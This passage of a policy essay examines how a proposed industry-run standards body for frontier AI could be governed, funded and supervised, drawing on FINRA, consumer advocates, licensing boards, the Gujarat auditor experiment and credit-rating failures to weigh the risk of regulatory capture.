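The effect would be mostly limited to the United States. Australia announced in November that it would pass laws setting mandatory safety requirements and creating a regulator to enforce them, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). An American industry body could still influence the Australian rules if officials there adopted its standards to save time.

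### When does cooperation become collusion?

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, because companies that agree on prices or output can make customers pay more. In September Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that frontier developers could work together on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. He replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and warned that doing so could look like "moat digging", an effort to protect their lead from newcomers.

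Whether Ferguson is right depends on what the developers would agree about. An agreement on how to measure a model's ability to design a virus has little effect on prices, and the companies may not need a waiver for it because US law already gives genuine standard-setting some protection from antitrust suits. An agreement on when to release models is much more dangerous to competition. Amodei has called for developers to slow progress, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis, and the standards body proposed in Hassabis's essay could coordinate a slowdown. Suppose three companies that each planned to release a new model every six months agree to release one every nine months instead. Each would save a third of its spending on new models, and none would have to fear a rival making its current product obsolete. Even if the companies did this out of sincere concern about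 safety, they could profit from it more than their customers would accept.

Because of that overlap, the terms of the slowdown are a better guide than motive. A slowdown that ends as soon as developers pass a published safety test, observed by an outside evaluator, has a purpose that others can check. If it has no end condition, or if the companies also discuss prices or customers, it looks much more like a cartel. Huang's and Zuckerberg's opposition makes a lasting cartel harder to run, since Meta could keep releasing models and take the others' customers as long as the rules don't apply to it.

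Developers can also cooperate in smaller ways. OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a contract to test each other's commercially available models and not keep each other's data. Each company would have an incentive to find faults in the other's models, which it might lack in a jointly run test. But the two could also informally agree not to embarrass each other, so the arrangement would be more convincing if they had to publish their findings.

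The antitrust laws have also protected victims of self-regulation. Hydrolevel, a small maker of boiler controls, won damages from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers because the society had no exemption from those laws. Thomas would exempt his SRO, as FINRA is exempt in practice, but in return a rival could object to the supervisor before a rule took effect and appeal to a court afterwards. If Congress granted a waiver to a body with no supervisor, a company in Hydrolevel's position might have no remedy, so the AI companies can reasonably ask for an exemption or for freedom from oversight, but not for both.

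### FINRA without the SEC

The Standards Authority might copy FINRA's industry funding and expertise but leave out what the government supplies, starting with compulsory membership. Suppose five developers would accept safety tests lasting at most one, two, three, four and six weeks respectively. If the law made them all join and the majority ruled, the test would last three weeks, because three of the five would accept a test that long. If members could leave, a body that wanted to keep all five could require only one week. If it required three, it would lose two members, which could then sell untested models in competition with the rest.

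It also leaves no one who can overrule the members. The SEC can add to, change or delete FINRA's rules, hear appeals from firms and enforce the law itself. It was slow to use such powers against FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, but it eventually made the NASD change how it disciplined its members. No agency would have these powers over the Standards Authority. If a reporter or whistleblower revealed that members had buried a bad test result, the body could choose not to act.

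The SEC oversees FINRA, but many people think this supervision is too light. Witnesses at a House hearing on FINRA in March generally agreed that it should be closer, according to PIABA's *FINRA’s Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*. One investor advocate called FINRA's current revision of its rulebook a path to appeasing the industry. PIABA represents lawyers who sue brokers, so it has an interest in highlighting that view.

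The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws a different lesson from the same history. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, hoped that the exchanges would lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". The self-regulators fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control. Cato expects the same to happen to an AI body that can keep a company out of the market, because the Constitution limits how far Congress can give such power to private bodies. Tighter federal control would bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Cato prefers several small private bodies, each specialising in one risk and answering to an agency that already handles that risk. Only the government could block or punish a company. Having several bodies would make it harder to capture the whole system at once. Developers might still look for the most lenient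 body. Cato acknowledges this problem and would limit it with a common federal minimum.

Some lawyers doubt that the full FINRA model is legal. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA's officials enforce federal law without the presidential or Senate appointment that the Constitution requires. His employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made this argument in court, but no court has yet struck down FINRA on that ground. The Standards Authority avoids the problem only because it would have no public power.

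An unsupervised body can still be useful if a regulator works beside it. American nuclear companies set up a body with no government supervisor after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects the same plants independently and can close them, so the industry's body does not have to do that job. The commission's closest equivalent in AI is CAISI, whose tests are voluntary. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. Some members of the companies' working group want the new body to run tests too, because they think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

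The names under discussion illustrate how hard it would be to find people who are both expert and independent. The reported candidates for scientific adviser include Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. He would probably not qualify as an independent governor under FINRA's definition, which excludes anyone with a material business relationship with a member, but an adviser need not meet that definition. Some people on the list had not been formally approached, according to 李, so the list shows only whom the founders had in mind.

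Strictly speaking, nobody could capture the Standards Authority as it stands, because it would be a private club with no public purpose to depart from. That would change if the government began to rely on it. Thomas suggests that the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which can exempt such agreements from antitrust liability, and that federal agencies could then buy only from companies that follow the resulting standards. He expects the first participants to set norms that persist after formal recognition, which would benefit the founders. The second test for capture, which looks for a shift away from an earlier position, would miss any favouritism that had existed from the start, because the earlier position would be the founders' own rules.

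Congress or the agency could avoid that by requiring a review of the body's existing standards when the body is recognized. Each standard would lapse on a fixed date unless the supervisor, after hearing from companies that had no part in drafting it, found that it served a purpose written into the statute. The founders would probably complain about the delay, but a modest staff could review a dozen or so standards, for perhaps five frontier developers, in a few months.

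## Do seats for users and the public prevent capture?

A supervisor could review a new body's founding standards in a few months, but the body's board might make decisions for decades. Most proposals for an AI regulator therefore include independent governors, and some critics also want seats for researchers, consumers or the public. The best evidence on whether such representation prevents capture comes from consumer advocates in US electricity regulation and public members of professional licensing boards.

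### Five ways to include outsiders

| Form | What the outsiders can do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent governors | Vote on everything | They have past ties to the industry or depend on its experts |
| Reserved seats for users | Vote, or only advise | The largest users take the seats, or other members outvote them |
| Publicly funded advocate | See the firms' evidence, answer it and appeal | The office is too small to contest much |
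| Public-interest group with legal standing | Join negotiations and take firms to court | The group goes soft, or pursues its own cause |
| Citizens chosen by lot | Hear evidence and recommend | Officials frame the question or ignore the answer |

In 1991, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "tripartism", which would give one public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat when the regulator negotiates with a firm, and the same right to sue as the regulator. Officials and firms could still cooperate, which often saves both money, but the group could expose a corrupt bargain and bring the case itself. Groups would compete for the role, so one that grew too friendly with the industry could lose it.

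A group with its own agenda could also wreck sensible agreements, and it would need funding. But tripartism doesn't require anyone to agree on the public interest in advance. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* similarly argues that it matters who can challenge a decision about AI, because people disagree about what the public interest requires.

### What consumer advocates achieved

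US electricity regulation has come fairly close to tripartism. State commissions set the prices utilities may charge, and between 1970 and 2003, 33 states created a public office to argue for customers. In 2009 the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. These offices have no vote, but they receive everything a utility files, can present their own witnesses and can appeal to the courts. Commissioners cannot simply ignore them, because a court may overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis in the evidence.

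In 2006, the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked the state utility commission to allow an 11% return on its shareholders' money. The state's Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%, and the commission allowed 10.045%.

Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, studied 1,349 price reviews of 186 utilities between 1980 and 2007. They adjusted for interest rates, fuel costs, state politics and lasting differences between states. Commissions in states with an advocate allowed returns about 0.45 percentage points lower. The average utility had $1.75 billion of shareholders' money invested, so the difference cost it

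0.0045 × $1,750 million ≈ $7.9 million a year

or 3.7% of its operating income. A household saved $6.12 a year. No household would hire a lawyer for that, which is why an office paid for by everyone can achieve something that 10,000 separate users, each with little at stake, cannot.

Advocates had a larger effect on how customers shared the bill. They shifted costs from households to businesses, saving the average household about $42 a year. Most advocates have a duty to represent every class of customer, but elected politicians usually appoint them, and Fremeth and colleagues expected this to make them especially attentive to voters. An advocate for computing users might likewise get small laboratories more hours mostly by taking them from large ones, with little effect on the supplier's profit.

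The $42 estimate relies on only three states that created an advocate after 1990. The estimate for returns relies on more states, but most of the offices that opened during the study did so by 1984, which leaves at most a few years of data from before they opened. The analysis also doesn't adjust for each year separately, so if commissions everywhere were cutting returns for reasons other than interest rates, it would credit some of that fall to the advocates. To check whether consumer-friendly states simply have both advocates and tougher commissions, Fremeth and colleagues used the presence of a state ombudsman to predict which states had an advocate, and found a larger effect of 0.83 points. This helps only if whatever led a state to create an ombudsman did not also influence its commissioners. A modest effect on returns seems likely, but its exact size is uncertain.

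In any given year, utilities in states with an advocate were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a price review. Customers gain from this when costs are rising, because the utility has to absorb the increase for longer. When costs are falling, the utility keeps its old prices until there is a review, and advocates rarely manage to force one.

Without a public advocate, the biggest customers may dominate the consumer side of hearings, as large industrial and commercial groups did at energy hearings in Ontario, Canada, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016). *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) found that Democratic state governments in the United States were more likely to create an advocate when they were less sure of re-election, apparently to protect their supporters under the next government.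 Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its advocate's office.

An advocate for computing users would need the same legal setting. If a centre can keep its operator's contract secret and doesn't have to give reasons for its decisions, the advocate has nothing to examine or appeal.

### Public members of licensing boards

American states license doctors, accountants, hairdressers and many other workers through boards. *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) identified 1,790 of these boards and found that the law required licence holders to be a majority on 85% of them.

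Many of the other boards had a professional majority in practice. Allensworth read the minutes of more than 80 boards and found that vacancies fell disproportionately on the public seats. Connecticut left a public seat on its board for shorthand reporters empty for five years. Accountants are by law a minority on California's accountancy board, but they had a majority at every meeting with minutes online, because only public members seemed to miss meetings. Some states also limit what public members may vote on. In South Carolina, the public member of the dental board cannot vote on licensing examinations, which determine who may compete with existing dentists.

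*Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2009) compared changes in the make-up of 65 medical boards with changes in how often they disciplined doctors, using data from four points between 1993 and 2003. The share of public members had no significant effect. Boards that gained the power to decide cases without consulting the rest of the state government took 1.66 more actions per 1,000 doctors, 23.5% above the average. Boards that gained staff also disciplined doctors more often.

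No board in the study had a public majority, and public members held 10% to 30% of the seats on most of them, so the result is weak evidence about a board like FINRA's. But according to Law and Hansen, medical boards usually need near unanimity, which should have given even a small minority some influence. An earlier study covering 1960 to 1977 found that public members did increase discipline, but it did not control for lasting differences between boards. The number of punishments is also a rough measure, since a board that disciplines more doctors may not be choosing the right ones.

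Public members can still change a discussion. *Public Members*, an article in the Journal of Medical Regulation, describes a case in which the physicians on Virginia's medical board thought a doctor's mistake was not too terrible because the patients had received some of their medication. The public members were more shocked, since they could imagine being the patients. One board member was so impressed that he helped persuade the legislature to raise the number of public seats from 2 of 17 to 4 of 18.

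### The North Carolina dentists

Public members cannot prevent capture if the board leaves them out of its work. North Carolina's dental board had eight seats: six for practising dentists elected by other dentists, one for a hygienist, and one for a "consumer" appointed by the governor. By 2003, people without dental licences were whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. A dentist ran the inquiry, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part.

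From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering teeth-whitening businesses run by non-dentists, and their suppliers, to stop. Many warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, although the state's law did not mention teeth whitening. An independent commission would have reviewed a formal rule, but it did not review the letters. The board also told shopping malls that whitening kiosks were breaking the law, and the non-dentists left the market.

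The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against North Carolina's dental board in 2010 and found ample evidence that teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the board argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that, as a state agency, it was exempt from federal antitrust law. The court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that if a "controlling number" of a state board's decision-makers actively compete in the market the board regulates, the board is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, not merely have the power to do so. It must be able to veto or change the decision and may not compete in the market itself.

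The case comes close to meeting all three tests for capture. The board existed to protect patients, it removed a cheaper service with little evidence that the service was dangerous, and its members' own profession had asked for this. The tests don't require bad faith, so the case could still count as capture even if the dentists sincerely believed that whitening was dentistry.

The ruling covers bodies that states create, so it would not bind a federal AI regulator. A state that put developers in charge of an AI body could face the same kind of lawsuit. The court did not define "controlling number", so it is unclear how many developers would be too many. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, asked whether the term might include a minority that can block decisions.

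### Counting votes on FINRA's board

That question matters for the AI proposals because a minority of industry governors can come close to control. Thomas models his design for an AI regulator on FINRA's board, which by his count has 12 public and 10 industry governors. If all 22 vote and a tie fails, industry governors voting together need two public governors to pass a rule, 12 to 10, and only one to block a rule, 11 to 11.

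If public governors outnumber industry governors by d seats, the industry must persuade more than d/2 public governors to pass a rule and at least d/2 to block one.

| Public governors' lead | Needed to pass a rule | Needed to block a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 seat | 1 | 1 |
| 2 seats | 2 | 1 |
| 3 seats | 2 | 2 |
| 4 seats | 3 | 2 |

Thomas wants a lead of two or three seats. A third seat makes it no harder for industry to pass a rule, but it doubles the number of governors industry must persuade to block one. Three is therefore better for AI safety, where blocking is probably the greater danger, because developers who dislike a proposed test only need the board to do nothing.

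Industry members can win a vote without persuading any public members if enough of those members are absent. FINRA's by-law *Meetings of Board; Quorum; Required Vote* lets the board act when a majority of its members are present, including at least half of the public governors. A majority of the votes then usually decides. On a board of 12 public and 10 industry governors, all ten industry governors could meet with six public ones and win 10 to 6. Even three public absences would give industry a 10 to 9 majority. FINRA's governors can join by phone or video, which makes this less likely than on the licensing boards. A stronger protection would be to cap industry's votes at each meeting at the number of public governors present.

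FINRA's real board differs slightly. In September 2024 it had 12 public governors and a seat for the chief executive, according to FINRA. By August 2026 it had 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. The industry governors would still need two more votes to pass a rule, but one could be the chief executive's.

FINRA bars its public governors from having business ties to brokers, but it allows past ties. One current public governor was chief financial officer of the broker Piper Sandler, and another was chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. InvestmentNews' *Finra names new members to its board* described three new governors as "seasoned industry veterans", although two of them were joining as public governors. Other public governors include two former SEC officials and a lawyer for a Texas teachers' pension fund. These backgrounds are not evidence that anyone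 votes with the industry, but two sympathetic public governors could be enough to swing a vote.

FINRA has pointed to the public majority on its board when critics questioned its independence. In a 2010 notice reproduced by Justia (2010), it told investors' representatives that this majority could protect them when the board chose the chair of its arbitration subsidiary. In June 2026 the board re-elected an industry executive, Scott Curtis of Raymond James, as its own chair, according to FINRA (2026). Industry governors hold 10 of the board's 22 votes, too few to elect a chair at a full meeting, so some of the other governors presumably supported him. They may have thought him the best candidate.

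### A veto over who counts as independent

Industry governors can also influence who joins the board. Brokers elect seven of FINRA's ten industry governors, and the whole board appoints the other three and all the public governors, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Thomas would go further and give industry governors a veto over new independent governors. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each candidate, who would then need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones.

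If one independent governor leaves a board of 12 independent and 10 industry governors, the remaining 11 independents could choose a successor by ordinary majority vote, even if all ten industry governors objected. Under Thomas's rule, five industry governors could block any candidate, because the other five would not be a majority of the industry governors. On a smaller board with four industry seats, two developers could block any candidate.

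Thomas wants both sides to approve independent governors because these governors must command the industry's respect, and he thinks joint approval is the most reliable way to find such people. He also wants the board to resist a politically motivated supervisor. Since the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies, a White House that chose the independent governors could control the body. Requiring industry's consent makes it harder for the White House to fill the board with loyalists. The independent governors also have a veto, so industry cannot install its friends without their agreement.

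But Thomas also wants governors with the skills of an activist investor, someone who buys shares in a company to challenge its managers. Managers rarely welcome such people, and developers could use the veto to keep out the candidates he describes. After several years, every independent governor would be someone at least half of the industry side had accepted. The veto would still give industry less power than some professions have over their licensing boards, because industry could reject names but not supply them. Slivinski reports in *Choosing the Gatekeepers* that laws in dozens of states make the state's governor pick board members from a list written by the profession's own association. Slivinski wrote for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against licensing rules.

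Vacancies are a larger problem. If seats stay empty while the two sides disagree, industry gains by rejecting every candidate. Two empty independent seats would turn a 12–10 board into a 10–10 one, where the independent governors could pass nothing by themselves, and a third would give industry a majority.

Letting the independent governors choose new members freely also has risks. They could pick successors like themselves until the board became a small club, or appoint people who did not understand the technology. But developers would still have their own seats, the supervisor and the courts to protect them. People harmed by a lenient board would have far fewer ways to respond, so an unlimited industry veto seems the greater risk. A limited veto would keep most of what Thomas wants. For example, industry could reject two nominees for each vacancy, and the third would take the seat unless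 the supervisor objected. The departing governor could stay on until the seat was filled, so that nobody gained from delay.

The first independent governors matter even more, because they will hold half of the veto over everyone appointed after them. Thomas suggests that Congress could name them in the law, or a committee of industry, supervisor, civil-society and political representatives could choose them.

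### Who can speak for users and for the public?

A shared computing centre has a list of its users, so they are fairly easy to find, but they don't all want the same thing. The students who do much of the academic research must run many experiments before a conference deadline, according to Gil and Jha, so they need a reliable place in the queue. Their work is also exploratory, which makes it hard to write the detailed proposals that supercomputing centres expect. A senior professor in a user seat might care more about winning one very large allocation. Some professors also work part-time for AI companies, so a strict independence rule would exclude some of the most experienced candidates. A centre could reserve one seat for a student or junior researcher, and require professors to give up paid work for its suppliers while they serve.

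Nearly everyone is exposed to AI risks, so nobody has a list of those affected. Consumer groups, unions, scientists and charities usually stand in for them, but these representatives may disagree with each other and with the people they speak for. They are also often absent. When the UN Security Council discussed AI risk in September 2026, technology executives spoke, but the scientist Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside government and industry, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. In Canada, campaigners wrote an open letter in October asking for permanent civil-society seats on the prime minister's new AI council (AI by All's *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*).

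Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues more broadly that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Her example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI executives signed with President Trump in late September. She objects that a few executives and officials made the decision in private, and that the companies' planned Standards Authority would be no more democratic. She quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Developers have no special authority to decide how much harm to accept, so this is a good argument for including other people.

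Her polling evidence is less useful for designing a board. In one poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. That is strong support for having standards, but it doesn't settle whether a particular test should last one week or four, or who should sit on the board. Representation also wouldn't guarantee accountability. North Carolina's dental board had a consumer member, but an outside agency and the courts still had to stop the letters.

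Representatives can also become insiders. Years of work with the same staff and executives can expose them to what James Kwak calls cultural capture. Philip Selznick called it co-optation when a body absorbs its critics, and Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* calls a more cynical version "participation-washing". FINRA generally limits governors to two three-year terms. Thomas prefers staggered terms of more than four years, as one way to protect the board from swings in party politics. Any governor who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever controls reappointment. A single long term without renewal would remove that reason but give friendships more time to form. Advocates are less exposed because their job is to oppose, but they sometimes settle with a utility before the hearing, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they got a good deal.

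Choosing citizens by lot avoids much of the risk of capture, since nobody can build influence with the members before the draw, and they serve too briefly to become insiders. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists several recent efforts to involve the public in AI policy, including a civic assembly in Snohomish and panels in Utah. The organisers still choose the question and the experts who explain it. Zhang, who ran such an assembly, therefore argues in *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that public research agencies should pay for them, so that companies do not. Once a panel dissolves, it also cannot check whether anyone followed its advice. A permanent advocate could do that by presenting the panel's recommendations to the board and appealing if the board rejected them without giving reasons.

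## Who should pay for such a body, and who should supervise it?

Public governors and consumer advocates depend on evidence that other people produce. A governor who votes on whether a model is safe to release will usually rely on an evaluator's report, and the evaluator has a reason to please whoever hires it. Economists have used a randomised trial to measure how strong this effect can be, though they studied factories, not AI developers.

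### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Many polluting factories in Gujarat, India, must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 factories moved to a new system and the rest kept the old one.

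Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent agency repeated the readings at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

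A simple calculation shows why the auditor's job security matters so much. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of m a year from a client and expects to keep the client for n more years, but a bad report would lose the client with probability d. Suppose also that a checker repeats a share q of the audits, and that an auditor caught lying pays a penalty p. Honesty is then the better choice if

q × p > d × m × n

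An AI evaluator might earn $2 million a year from a developer, expect five more years of work, and think that reporting a failed test would give it a 50% chance of losing the contract. It would then expect to lose $5 million by reporting the failure. If checkers repeat one evaluation in ten, the penalty for lying must exceed $50 million to deter it, which is probably more than such a firm could pay. If evaluators are assigned at random, the developer can't replace one for reporting a failure, so even a small penalty is enough.

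The researchers introduced their changes as a package, so the trial can't show whether central payment would have worked without the repeat checks. Those checks would also be harder to do in AI. Anyone with the right equipment can measure soot again and compare it with a legal limit, but the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the outside audits in OpenAI's June plan rely on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model could help someone design a virus, one of them may have lied, or the test may be unreliable. Random assignment would still remove evaluators' fear of losing a client, but the threat of being caught lying would be weak until the tests became repeatable.

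### What went wrong with credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, are the usual example of what can go wrong when companies pay their own examiners. Until the early 1970s, investors bought the ratings. The agencies then began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. A company could ask several agencies for a provisional view and hire the most generous one.

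The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for the US government, found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The way rating agencies were paid explains only part of this failure, because their models also relied on bad assumptions about house prices.

Issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary company bonds, and those ratings held up much better than the ratings of mortgage securities. One likely reason is that thousands of companies issue bonds, so no single one matters much to an agency. A few banks arranged most of the mortgage securities and could take a great deal of business elsewhere. Frontier AI looks more like the mortgage market. An evaluator with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

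In May 2010 the US Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have had a board assign credit rating agencies to rate new structured-finance securities. Congress replaced it with a study in the final law, and issuers still choose who rates their securities. A proposal to assign evaluators to AI developers would probably meet similar resistance, even soon after a disaster.

### Auditors under the White House accord

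American developers are about to hire their own auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord asks each developer for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors on the company's board receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

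On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026). They also aim to have the board committee review compliance by the January date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have settled the standards.

The companies choose and pay the auditor and write the standards, which is close to the system that failed in Gujarat. In *I audit tech companies for a living*, a 2026 Federal News Network commentary, a professional auditor argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. He would gain from rules that create work for firms like his, but the Gujarat results support his point.

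Banning fees that depend on the result would not solve the problem, because a developer could still pay a strict evaluator in full and hire a more lenient one the next year. In the formula above, d would stay well above zero. Anthropic's draft bill takes this approach, letting developers pay their evaluators if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft does require evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, which makes it harder to hide the worst findings.

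The signatories could reduce the problem without a new law by publishing each auditor's name and fee and explaining any change of auditor. US public companies must already announce when they change their financial auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. Publishing this information would not stop a signatory from shopping for a lenient auditor, but investors and reporters would know about it.

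In September a coalition of campaign groups asked Senate leaders to make audits mandatory and independent, in a letter published by ARI (2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute also wants audits for every frontier developer, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Audits could be mandatory, as they were in Gujarat, and still be weak if the developer chose the auditor.

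### A levy on computing power

Thomas would fund his SRO through a charge on the companies that supply computing power, which would pass it on to all their customers. The body would set its own budget with its supervisor's approval. Congress would set a minimum and maximum charge as a share of spending on computing, so that nobody could underfund the body and it couldn't grow without limit.

If providers supply $400 billion of computing a year and the law allows a levy of between 0.02% and 0.1%, the body would receive between $80 million and $400 million a year. Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year, so the minimum would pay for 80 of them and nothing else. CAISI, the federal testing centre, has an appropriation of $15 million. A draft law from June would authorise $100 million a year and let CAISI pay experts more than the normal federal scale, according to the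 Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). But authorising money only permits Congress to provide it later, and Congress never provided the $2.6 billion that a task force wanted for the National AI Research Resource.

American accounting has a similar arrangement. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The audited companies and brokers fund the board, so the accounting firms cannot threaten to withhold its money. Accounting firms can still gain influence in other ways. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and it paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

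A computing levy would separate payers from members less clearly, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and also build AI models. Some of the largest payers would therefore have a direct interest in how strict the body was. The minimum rate is the main protection, because it limits what they could gain by lobbying for a lower rate. The law would also have to apply the levy to computing that companies supply to themselves. Otherwise a developer with its own data centres would pay less than a smaller rival that rents.

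Universities and public computing centres that rent from these providers would pay the levy too. At 0.1%, it would add $1,000 to a $1 million bill. That is too little to justify an exemption, and others would then ask for one too.

### Conditions on public computing money

Taxpayers pay for most shared AI compute, so suppliers have less chance to influence a centre by withholding money. The larger risk is that public money ends up with companies that did not need it. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, call this problem value capture. They recommend that governments:

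1. insulate their computing strategies from industry lobbying;
2. make purchases part of a wider industrial strategy for computing;
3. consider attaching conditions to users' access;
4. provide other resources as well, so that many kinds of organisation can benefit;
5. consider separate measures against market concentration.

Davies and Vipra warn that schemes which help users buy from commercial providers risk "simply subsidising incumbent companies". That depends on how quickly providers can add chips. Suppose a market has 100 million chip-hours a year and private customers spend $300 million on them, so an hour costs $3. The government then gives researchers $30 million in vouchers. If providers cannot add chips and private customers keep spending the same amount, the price rises to $3.30. Researchers get about 9 million hours, private customers lose the same number, and providers collect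 an extra $30 million for the same amount of computing. If providers can add chips at the old price, researchers get 10 million extra hours and private customers lose none.

A government with a tight chip market should therefore prefer to pay for new capacity. The South Korean centre does this, though the state also plans to offer vouchers. The American pilot's donated cloud credits may not add any chips, but they cost taxpayers little.

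The body could require users to publish their results or release the models they train with free computing time. This would spread the benefits, and outsiders could check whether users had complied. It would also put off small firms that need to keep their work private, so the conditions should probably be stricter for larger subsidies.

The advice about lobbying is the hardest to turn into a rule, because officials designing these programmes need to ask suppliers what is possible. Davies and Vipra based their research on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, two round tables and published documents, so the five measures are informed judgement rather than tested remedies. A government could start by disclosing its meetings with suppliers and the changes it made to the programme afterwards.

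### What a supervisor can do

A supervisor has several ways to correct a body that industry runs, and each misses something.

| Power | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A rule takes effect only if the supervisor accepts it | Rules that nobody proposes |
| Veto | A rule takes effect unless the supervisor objects | The same, and bad rules that a busy supervisor overlooks |
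| Backstop rule-making | The supervisor demands a rule by a deadline and writes its own if the response is poor | Rules that the supervisor does not want either |
| Court review | Someone whom a decision harms asks a judge to overturn it | Most harm from rules that do not exist |
| Publication | Outsiders can see drafts, votes and reasons | Anything that nobody has time to read |
| Expiry date | A rule or privilege lapses unless someone renews it | Whatever the members can easily renew |

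Thomas would require government approval for every new rule, because US courts do not let a private body's rules bind anyone without it. In practice, this requirement can give the government a veto. Under US securities law, a rule proposed by a self-regulatory organization can take effect by default if the Securities and Exchange Commission misses its deadlines.

Approval and veto powers protect rivals from a rule designed to exclude them, but they don't help if the members want no rule at all. Thomas therefore also wants backstop rule-making, which would combine the SEC's power to rewrite rules with FERC's power to order the industry body for grid reliability to propose a standard on a particular subject. FERC cannot impose consequences if that body's response is inadequate.

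FERC's experience suggests that a deadline alone can get an industry body to act quickly. In April 2013 gunmen damaged a large electricity substation near San Jose, California. In March 2014 FERC gave the industry body 90 days to propose a standard for protecting such sites, and it responded within 80. But FERC gave that order nearly a year after the attack, so the power to set deadlines only works if the supervisor is paying attention.

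Court review favours the regulated companies, because a developer can sue over a rule it dislikes, while a person at risk from a missing rule usually has nothing to challenge. US judges rarely order an agency to act unless a law requires a specific step. If Congress wrote the supervisor's deadlines into the statute, a court could recognise a missed deadline as a breach. Congress would also have to say who could sue, and a publicly funded advocate would be a sensible choice.

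Publication works best when somebody has the job of checking what companies publish. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says California's frontier AI law relies on developers to design and disclose their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. The report's list of contributors notes that one author now works for Anthropic, another for California's emergency services office, and one adviser for OpenAI, which suggests that few people can do the checking. A standards body could publish the same kind of list for everyone who drafts its rules.

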